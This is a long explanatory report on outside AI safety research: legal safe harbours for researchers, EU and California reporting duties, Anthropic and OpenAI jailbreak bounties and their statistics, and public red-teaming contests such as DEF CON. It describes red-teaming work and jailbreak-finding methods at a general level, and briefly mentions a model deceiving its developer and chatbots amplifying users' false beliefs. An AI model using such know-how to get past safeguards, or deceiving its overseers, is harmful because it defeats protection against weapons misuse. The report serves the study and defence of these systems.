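A developer that promises not to sue researchers has to expect criminals to claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues' first answer is to judge people by what they did. The promise doesn't cover anyone who broke the rules by selling a jailbreak or using it to hurt people, so the company can still sue them. The approach comes from an earlier proposal to protect people who study social media platforms.

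I̶t works well for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway.

 

The argument is weaker for accounts, because if a company leaves an account open while the user collects instructions for growing a pathogen, the user will still have those instructions after a later ruling of bad faith.

For accounts, the proposal is therefore that researchers register in advance by submitting a form with their names, affiliations, account keys, timetable and the forbidden subjects they plan to test. When the company's monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a matching form and could suspend the account if there was none. If they found one, they would check that the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, that the flagged conversations fitted the stated plan and that the researcher had kept to the disclosure rules. A company that still had doubts could suspend the account and contact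 the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who would decide within about 30 days.

Another option is to let universities and non-profit organisations choose the researchers. Each institution would receive its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan already has a similar role for researchers who want Meta's social media data. However, a developer could pick a handful of friendly institutions and leave out its critics.

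Both schemes favour people with an employer to vouch for them. Southen, whom the paper lists as an author without an affiliation, might well have failed the first check. For the most dangerous subjects, developers will probably keep preferring small vetted programmes, which come with non-disclosure terms. Registration looks more useful for the large body of research on bias, privacy and ordinary harmful content, where a mistaken approval would do limited damage. The paper says that the trade-off between wider research and misuse needs more empirical study.

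### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already had one, but it was unclear whether it covered work on bias and other harmful outputs. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics asked for it to cover harmful outputs more generally. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared the wording would cover any disc player with AI in it.

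The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains the refusal. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, accepted that the research was socially important and probably did not infringe copyright, but she refused because she did not think section 1201 was preventing it. The researchers were studying services that companies run on their own computers, and a company can close an account regardless of copyright law. She quoted the safe harbour paper's observation that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

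The Register also doubted that the researchers' work counted as circumvention under the act. They had pointed to account requirements, request limits and the safeguards that block harmful answers, but on the evidence before her, none of these seemed to control access to a copyrighted work. Nobody had settled whether a model can be copyrighted, and a person who types into a chatbot may never gain access to the model itself.

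The Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, published the final rule on 28 October 2024. The rule also records a disagreement within the government. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed that section 1201 did not apply to most of the research but thought certain prompts might count as circumvention. It believed the academics who said the law was discouraging them, and supported an exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, sided with the Register of Copyrights against an exemption and urged Congress to take up the matter.

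Researchers did not get the exemption, but the Register's reasoning still helps them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "good news" because it indicates that common methods of AI research do not by themselves violate section 1201. It is less secure than an exemption, since the Register decided on a thin record and a court with better evidence about a particular safeguard could disagree. It also does not change researchers' liability under the computer-misuse act or the terms of service.

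### What companies promise

In early 2024, OpenAI came closest to a full legal safe harbour. After reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its protection for security research to "academic research related to model safety", although it was unclear what that phrase covered. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed adversarial testing if the tester immediately reported any forbidden output. Longpre and colleagues found no safe harbour at Google, Inflection or Midjourney. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

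The newer safety bounties permit the tests they list, which is progress for people who study hijacked agents. It is less certain whether other tests are permitted. Some developers, such as Anthropic and xAI, provide an e-mail address for unpaid reports, but this does not guarantee that researchers will keep the accounts they used to find the flaws.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne offered companies on its platform a standard safe harbour for AI research. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or draw out unintended behaviour. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne wanted to build on its older safe harbour for security research and the Justice Department's 2022 policy. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance adopts two of the academics' main demands in some form. A company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it cannot later withdraw protection from research that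 qualified. If the two sides disagree, they are supposed to consult accepted good practice, but the guidance names no arbitrator.

New programmes get the older security version automatically, but companies have to choose the AI version. A badge on the programme's page shows which versions a company has adopted, so researchers can check before starting. Adoption does not extend a programme to more products. The guidance covers legal action but does not mention suspended accounts, so a careful researcher would ask about those separately and get the answer in writing.

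### What the law requires of developers

Lawmakers have mostly put duties on developers and left researchers' protection to the companies. The main rules bind different parties.

| Rule | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants | The main high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
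| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | No developer directly; it gives a power to the EU's scientific panel | August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers that sign it | Published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year | January 2026 |
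| US defence authorisation act for 2024, section 1542 | The Defense Department | December 2023 |

Article 73 requires a provider to tell national authorities about a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

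Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers such as OpenAI and Google to test their models adversarially and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. They must also describe their "internal and/or external adversarial testing" in their technical documentation, according to the act's text as quoted by Longpre and colleagues. The "or" means a developer could meet this requirement using only its own staff. Authorities must not disclose confidential information, so the public may not learn how many incidents developers have reported.

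Article 90 lets the scientific panel, a group of independent specialists who advise the AI Office, issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The European Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model. A researcher who isn't on the panel can't issue an alert but could take evidence to a panel member.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with Article 55, contains the closest thing to an official safe harbour. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, they must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model,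 including a version with few safeguards.

Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, in court or by technical means, for what they find and publish. The evaluators must respect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is a much stronger guarantee than the 2024 policies gave, but it appears to protect only evaluators whom a developer has admitted, so someone who finds a jailbreak on an ordinary account would have difficulty relying on it.

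California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must also accept reports from the public, and its first public summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. Large developers must publish the extent to which they used outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to use any. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, so the law is firmer than the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The law protects certain employees who raise concerns, but not outside researchers.

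These reporting duties also apply mainly when harm has occurred. Three of California's four kinds of critical incident require actual injury or other harm, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak before anyone misuses it, neither California's law nor the EU's incident rules would generally require the developer to report it.

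The US defence act is the only one of these laws that calls for an AI bug bounty. It required the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer to develop one within 180 days, if money was available, for foundation models that the department was bringing into its operations. The officer may run the programme but does not have to. The act does not require commercial developers to open bounties of their own. The June 2024 proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) observed that Congress had encouraged companies to offer bounties and legal protection for security research but had not done the same for AI safety.

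## Using a bounty to test a safeguard against misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI use some of their bounties to measure how well a safeguard holds. They ask skilled people to try to get forbidden help with weapons from a model, and see how far they get. The big prizes go to universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, because a novice building a weapon would need the model's help many times. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions that a model's answers must meet to give a novice serious help. The answers must be reliable, since a novice can't check them. They must also cover nearly every step and be detailed and specific.

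The paper's title is Anthropic's name for a kind of filter. Staff list permitted and forbidden subjects, a language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's messages, and another checked the model's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway.

### How a round works

The organiser starts by choosing the forbidden questions, which should resemble what an attacker needs but be safe to share. The choice greatly affects the result. In Anthropic's first round, more than 30 reports had a passing answer to the easiest of the ten questions, and only four had one to the hardest.

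The organiser must then define a full answer. Anthropic puts each question to a version of the model without safeguards and lists the details that recur in its answers, such as a particular temperature. Another language model counts how many of these details a tester has extracted. In the first round, an answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the model without safeguards.

Testers then get access to the guarded model. Anthropic told its first group how the system was built, which a real attacker would have to work out. It also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. In later rounds, it gave them sample questions with the marking schemes.

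When a tester submits a set of passing answers, the organiser has to confirm that the jailbreak is universal, meaning that one method works across the whole set without the tester supplying parts of the answers. This takes judgement, and a yes-or-no verdict loses information. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores breadth by degree, along with three other qualities.

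The organiser then pays the tester. Anthropic uses a sliding scale that pays more for broader jailbreaks and more detailed answers. The company later added 5% for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail, and cut the rewards for narrower jailbreaks.

Finally, the company retrains its filters and starts again. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial of this step. Staff divided about 16,000 attack prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying a new one can take days. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of the material from a test of graduate-level biology, up from 17.9%.

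### The prototype

For the first round, in 2024, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the filters at least three times. Over two months, participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and submitted 113 reports, and the programme paid out $95,000.

No report answered all ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, although nine answered more than six. No tester matched the unguarded model on more than six questions, even across all their reports combined.

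Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious. From usage logs, the researchers estimated that testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate using the hours testers reported, and note that this may make it too high.

Anthropic could not have sold this system, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks nearly half of all traffic will also stop many attacks, so the result is weak evidence about a filter that customers would tolerate.

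The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on excluding one apparently successful report. In that case, a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) through after the filter flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues blamed the installation, not the classifier. That is fair when judging whether the classifier works, but an attacker would still have received the answers. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic accepts that such failures are "legitimate vulnerabilities".

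The marking scheme was weaker than the filters. Many of the best reports earned points simply for being long, or by getting the model to answer a more innocent question than the one on the list. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. When they ran a sample of the testers' prompts on a model with no safeguards, only about 16% produced a passing answer. With both filters in place, 0.5% did.

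### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the safeguard designed to block questions about chemical weapons. The test had eight levels, with one question each. On the third day, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of effort. The later safeguards report describes the 339 as people who had beaten the first level, so more people may have tried.

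Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline because the participant had fed in parts of the last answer and changed the method considerably for some other questions. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal, although they too had produced detailed answers to every question. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

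The distinction between one success and four matters to engineers, who want to know whether a single method defeats the whole filter. It matters less to the public, because someone who needs eight answers can use several methods to get them, though this takes more work.

The automatic marker made mistakes in the demo as well. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that a corrected marker would have changed 0.26% of all results, and re-marked the entries of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. The pass marks also varied, from 42% of the unguarded model's average on one question to 91% on another, according to the scores in the safeguards report.

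Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned instantly whether each answer was correct, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could have patched them. But a real attacker has no deadline, and the demo would have looked like a complete success for the filters if it had ended after five days.

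By this time Anthropic had a version that was practical to use. Like the demo, it covered chemical weapons. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

### The second generation

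In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited testers to attack updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on 22 May it moved the testers to the new Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares how four designs fared against human testers. In the paper, a jailbreak is high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with half the detail the unguarded model gives. The paper's table lists a jailbreak as universal if it gets answers to all eight.

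| Filter design | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
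| The same, with a first stage that reads the model's internal activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks of the first design. The one universal jailbreak of the second design took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty found one for the third design, but experts outside it did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours.

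The reduction in computation is easier to establish than the gain in robustness. The final design needs about a thirtieth as much computation as the first, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The company also announced an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the original paper to 0.05%. Compared with the first design in the table, the drop is about a third.

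The robustness figures are based on very few high-risk jailbreaks. If the final design had been exactly as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers more guidance. The higher reward and extra guidance should have made jailbreaks easier to find, which counts in the new filters' favour, but the new questions may have been harder.

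Government testers also attacked these filters. According to Burges Salmon, a law firm that summarised the joint work, UK AISI and US CAISI found universal jailbreaks in versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and their findings led to design changes.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts could win $10,000. Testing began on 16 September 2025.

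OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the set to five biology questions and listed no prize for using several prompts. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In July, OpenAI doubled the reward, made the programme permanent and added GPT-5.6, which was the only model in scope after 27 July.

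Fewer questions make the prize easier to win. Suppose a prompt gets a full answer to any given question 80% of the time. Its chance of getting full answers to ten in a row is 11%, compared with 33% for five. Requiring a single prompt to work on every question makes the prize harder to win. In Anthropic's demo, three entrants passed every level without a clearly universal method. Under OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rules, they could have received only a discretionary award, so the prize could go unclaimed even if people got past the safeguard.

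None of these announcements includes results. OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won, and its non-disclosure agreement keeps participants from saying. The doubled reward doesn't show whether anyone won either, since a company might raise a prize because nobody has won it, or because somebody has and it wants more reports. Anthropic's published rounds have many faults, but readers can at least find them and argue about them.

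### What 3,000 hours without a success can prove

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then

e^(−*rT*)

This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. For 3,000 hours, *r* is 3 ÷ 3,000, or one find per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of finding something, so this is the 95% upper bound on the rate. The same method, adjusted for the rounds that did produce finds, gives the following bounds.

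| Test | Hours | Finds | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, cautious estimate of effort | 3,000 | 0 | One per 1,000 hours |
| Prototype, central estimate | 4,720 | 0 | One per 1,580 hours |
| Demo, universal jailbreaks only | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Demo, all who passed eight levels | 3,700 | 4 | One per 400 hours |
| Final second-generation filters | 1,736 | 0 | One per 580 hours |

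The final filters have a looser bound than the prototype only because people spent less time attacking them. Even the prototype's bound allows a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of work. At that rate, ten people working 40 hours a week would find one every two and a half weeks on average.

All of this assumes that finds come at a constant rate, and the demo is good evidence that they don't. If finds had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four coming in the last two would have been 0.7%. Even if half of the total effort came in those two days, perhaps because of the prizes, the chance would have been only 6%. People had to learn how the filters behaved and work through the levels before they could succeed, so an organiser can infer little about the next hundred hours of an attack from the first hundred.

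Pooling everyone's hours also hides differences in skill. If experts contributed only 100 of the 3,000 hours and the other participants had no real chance of finding anything, the bound for experts would be one find per 33 hours, which is a weak assurance.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests how large such differences can be. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations assembled by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations (1.8%) and 231 of the experts' (46%) were universal. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, the counts were 63 (6.3%) and 385 (77%).

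The UK institute's specialists also find jailbreaks much faster than one per 1,000 hours, though they test different systems and use different criteria for success. Davies (2025), a member of UK AISI, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but it also reports that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A developer can therefore improve a safeguard substantially and still have one that a good team can defeat within a working day.

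Automation makes the calculation even less reliable, because one person with a program can make thousands of attempts in an hour. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For such attacks, money may be a better measure than hours. Timm and colleagues estimate that a random search costs about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

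Neither random search nor the experts found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues therefore give only a lower bound on the cost of finding one, for the same reason that a bounty without a winner gives only an upper bound on the success rate. None of the 1,000 random combinations worked, so the success rate per combination is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

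New attack methods are the hardest to account for. Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack that got past the first-generation filters, and no amount of earlier testing with older methods could have quantified the risk from them. Once someone publishes a method, the next attacker can use it without spending hours searching for one.

### How the results entered Anthropic's safety case

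Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections once the company could not rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards had to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as a requirement to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, not to stop every conceivable attack.

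The policy also required red teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic's main evidence was the February demo. Only four of the 339 participants answered all eight questions, and they each needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last one. Anthropic argued that an attacker with a working jailbreak would likewise have to adapt it to each new question, and would have no marker to help.

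The report also argued that jailbroken answers were poorer. Across the eight questions, they scored about 69% as many points as the unguarded model's answers. The report calls the unguarded scores "consistently much higher", but in its own figures the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on at least one question, 4.8 points to 4.4. As the company acknowledges, participants moved on as soon as they had passed, so the scores don't show how much more they could have extracted.

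In a small trial, Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no background in biology to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and an expert's jailbreak built into a tool. Those using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the rest. Those with the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, even though they had three days and the others had two. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against applying the result to other jailbreaks.

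The largest gap in the argument is that Anthropic deployed different filters from the ones in the demo. The deployed filters were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic admits they might be less robust. It tried to address this by replaying attacks that had worked in an earlier bounty. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the older system. These results are useful evidence that the company had learned from the bounty, but they cover only attacks it already knew about.

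Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If a fix takes five days, this allows for a new public jailbreak every 25 to 50 days. At the prototype's upper bound of one find per 1,000 hours, outsiders who together spent 40 hours a day and published everything they found would produce one every 25 days. The February demo alone drew more than 500 hours a day. The bounty results therefore cannot support the expectation by themselves. Anthropic also relied on few people wanting to break such narrow filters, and on its own ability to notice a jailbreak and repair the damage quickly.

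The continuing bounty was part of that second defence, since it gave people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling it. Rewards ran from $1,500 to $26,000, and Anthropic calculated that the maximum would pay a skilled tester $520 an hour if they succeeded after 50 hours' work. Testers spent 3,700 hours on the demo and found one universal jailbreak, so a $26,000 reward would average about $7 an hour across all their work. The company said it would watch black markets for signs that jailbreaks were worth more than it was paying, and might raise its rewards if they were.

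In its early 2026 risk report, Anthropic still cited bug bounties as one of the ways it had assessed the filters on Claude Opus 4.6. It rated the risk that its models would help someone produce a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible".

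## Public contests, from image cropping to AI agents

In a vetted bounty, the company picks the testers and usually keeps their findings private. A public contest lets in almost anyone, and its organisers normally publish at least a summary of the results. The early contests looked for bias and paid very little. The larger ones since 2025 have partnered with government institutes, and they test whether people can make AI agents break their rules.

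### Twitter's bias bounty and its successors

In 2020, Twitter users complained that the site's tool for cropping preview pictures was racially biased. The company studied the tool, published its analysis and withdrew part of the tool. It then held a contest in 2021 for outsiders to find harms that its staff had missed. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), entrants received Twitter's code and the model that predicted which part of a picture people would notice first. They had one week to submit a written argument and code that reproduced the harm.

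Four judges scored the entries. They gave more points for harm from ordinary pictures than from doctored ones, and more for stereotyping or underrepresentation than for economic or psychological harm. They then adjusted the score for factors such as severity, the number of people affected and the strength of the evidence. Five winners shared $7,000, including a first prize of $3,500, and about 25 other entrants got nothing. Two of the organisers later wrote that the entries covered many biases beyond race and gender, and that some came from people with no background in machine learning.

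The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, pointed out that the scoring gave entrants a reason to ignore small groups such as trans people, because a harm earned more points if it affected more people. It also regretted that Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores or pay the users who had first complained. AlgorithmWatch, another campaign group, objected that Twitter had opened up a fairly unimportant tool while keeping its timeline and advertising algorithms closed. This objection seems fair, because Twitter had partly withdrawn the cropping tool before the contest began, so there was little left to fix.

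When Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024, they found five programmes, all run by American organisations. They searched only in English, so they may have missed some elsewhere.

| Organiser | Year | Task | Prize pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Show harm from the image-cropping tool | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit | 2022 | Build a model that labels the skin tone, gender and age of synthetic faces | $16,000 |
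| US Defense Department | 2024 | Find discriminatory answers from a chatbot | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Find bias in customers' models, by invitation | Varies with the customer and the bias |
| Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | 2024 | Three contests, on chatbot failures, extremist images and tree planting | About $10,000 each |

The count of five is generous because it includes two contests that may be useful but in which nobody reported bias in a product that the public uses. Bias Buccaneers asked people to build a new model that worked equally well for different groups, and Humane Intelligence's third contest, held with the Indian Forest Service, was about choosing sites for trees. Kucenko and colleagues found no company except Twitter that had run a bias bounty on its own AI.

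The Defense Department's contest comes closest to what people usually mean by a bias bounty. The office that Congress had told to develop an AI bug bounty ran it for six weeks. Anyone in the United States could enter, and entrants didn't need to program. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize after finding that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. The department said this was the first of two contests, but Kucenko and colleagues could find no information about the second.

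### Should the affected communities own the bounty?

Some critics think that better prizes and scoring would not be enough. A paper on a workshop about queer people's views of bias bounties, summarised by Kucenko and colleagues, argues that a bounty cannot be effective unless the affected community owns it. A company that runs its own bounty decides what counts as bias, how serious each case is and whether to act on it, although it has an interest in finding little. Participants also bear risks that ordinary bug hunters don't. They may have to read hateful material about themselves, and explaining why an answer is harmful may reveal someone's sexuality to people who did not know.

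Community ownership would address the first part of this complaint, because a community group could write its own definitions, rank the harms and publish the results. But it still couldn't retrain the model, and the workshop paper acknowledges that companies have little incentive to act on what bounties find. A community-run bounty would therefore need outside pressure on the company, such as from a regulator or bad publicity. No affected community owned any of the five programmes, so nobody knows whether the arrangement would work.

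Kucenko and colleagues propose the smaller step of designing bounties with the people affected. They observe that most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even in contests that anyone could enter.

Globus-Harris and colleagues, whose work the same survey reviews, tried to judge entries mathematically. An entrant submits a group of people for whom the model performs badly, along with a better model for that group. A program checks the improvement on data the entrant has not seen and merges the better model into the old one. The organiser can base the reward on the sizes of the group and the improvement. If a group makes up 2% of users and the entrant cuts its error rate from 30% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by 0.2 percentage points. The same improvement for a group ten times larger would reduce it by 2 points, so a reward based on the overall reduction would again favour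 work on large groups. The method also can't correct for people whom the data leaves out.

### DEF CON 2023

The DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023 brought public testing to a much bigger audience. Thousands of people tried to make chatbots misbehave, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Red Teaming Large Language Models at DEF CON 31*. AI companies, community colleges and civil society groups took part, with White House backing. The event covered more than security because the organisers based it on the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and its risk management framework, according to the White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023).

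Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and whose team had set up the Twitter bounty, co-wrote the report on the results. In ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, she concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate prompt hacks than about the more ordinary danger of a chatbot confirming or amplifying its user's false beliefs. Most bounties still don't pay for reports of this behavior.

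The organisers promised to share the data with the companies to help them improve their models. Humane Intelligence also reused the data in May 2024 for its first bias contest, in which beginners looked for gaps in the data and wrote prompts to fill them.

### Proving the documentation wrong

The next year's event at DEF CON, Generative Red Team 2, used a stricter standard for what counted as a finding. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, combined with a filter called WildGuard. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 reports. Participants won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

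To win money, participants had to show that OLMo fell short of its model card, the document stating its purpose and performance. The organisers had deliberately put claims in the card that the model could not meet. Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether a flaw mattered, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card. Volunteers helped participants argue with the judges and improve their reports.

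Many hackers reported a single prompt that had produced a bad answer, and the judges sent most such reports back. An invented example shows why. Suppose the card claims that a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests. Even if that is true, someone who tries 100 harmful requests has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one through, so one success gives the judges no new information. If 12 of the 100 get through, the claim is doubtful, because a filter that really blocked 95% would let 12 or more through only about 0.4% of the time.

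This calculation assumes that the participant did not choose the 100 requests after seeing which ones worked. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer so that the judges could check whether someone had left out cases where the model behaved well.

On the first day, the judges introduced a $50 award for an interesting single prompt and kept the $500 award for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants realised they could produce jailbreaks in bulk at $50 each, so by that evening the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer was annoyed first by the rejections and then by the rule change, but he kept going and earned $2,350, including two $500 awards and $1,000 for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

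The event changed the documentation and taught the developers more about their system. A policy researcher noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice, which OLMo readily gave and sometimes got wrong, so the judges rewrote the card to rule out that use. While going through the reports, they also discovered that they had connected WildGuard more permissively than they expected. When the filter flagged a harmful request, the system only prompted OLMo to refuse, although it could have inserted a refusal itself. Participants also found jailbreaks that the safety programme had not accounted for, which the Allen Institute could use in developing the next versions.

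Correcting a model card has a limited effect, though. A careful business can learn from the card not to build a legal service on OLMo, but the model can still give bad legal advice to someone who has never read it. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers should also list the uses for which they have evidence and treat all others as unsupported. Few developers of general-purpose models would like that, since they sell their models for general use.

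The statistical standard also requires a lot of work. Each report resembles a small scientific paper, and the judges sometimes needed an expert in law or had to work out whether a chemical formula described something dangerous. Requiring statistical proof would be wrong for failures that a developer cannot accept even once, such as usable instructions for a weapon.

### An unpublished American exercise and a Singaporean one

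In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a smaller event with Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways to bypass their safeguards. NIST never published the results. One participant confirms this in a short blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and hints that the change of US administration in January 2025 was the cause. *Wired* first reported the story in August 2025.

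The political explanation depends on press reports and the participant's hint, so it is less certain than the fact that the report never appeared. Without the report, other developers could not check whether the 139 methods worked on their own products. The number alone is of little use to them because it doesn't show how serious the failures were or how many shared a cause.

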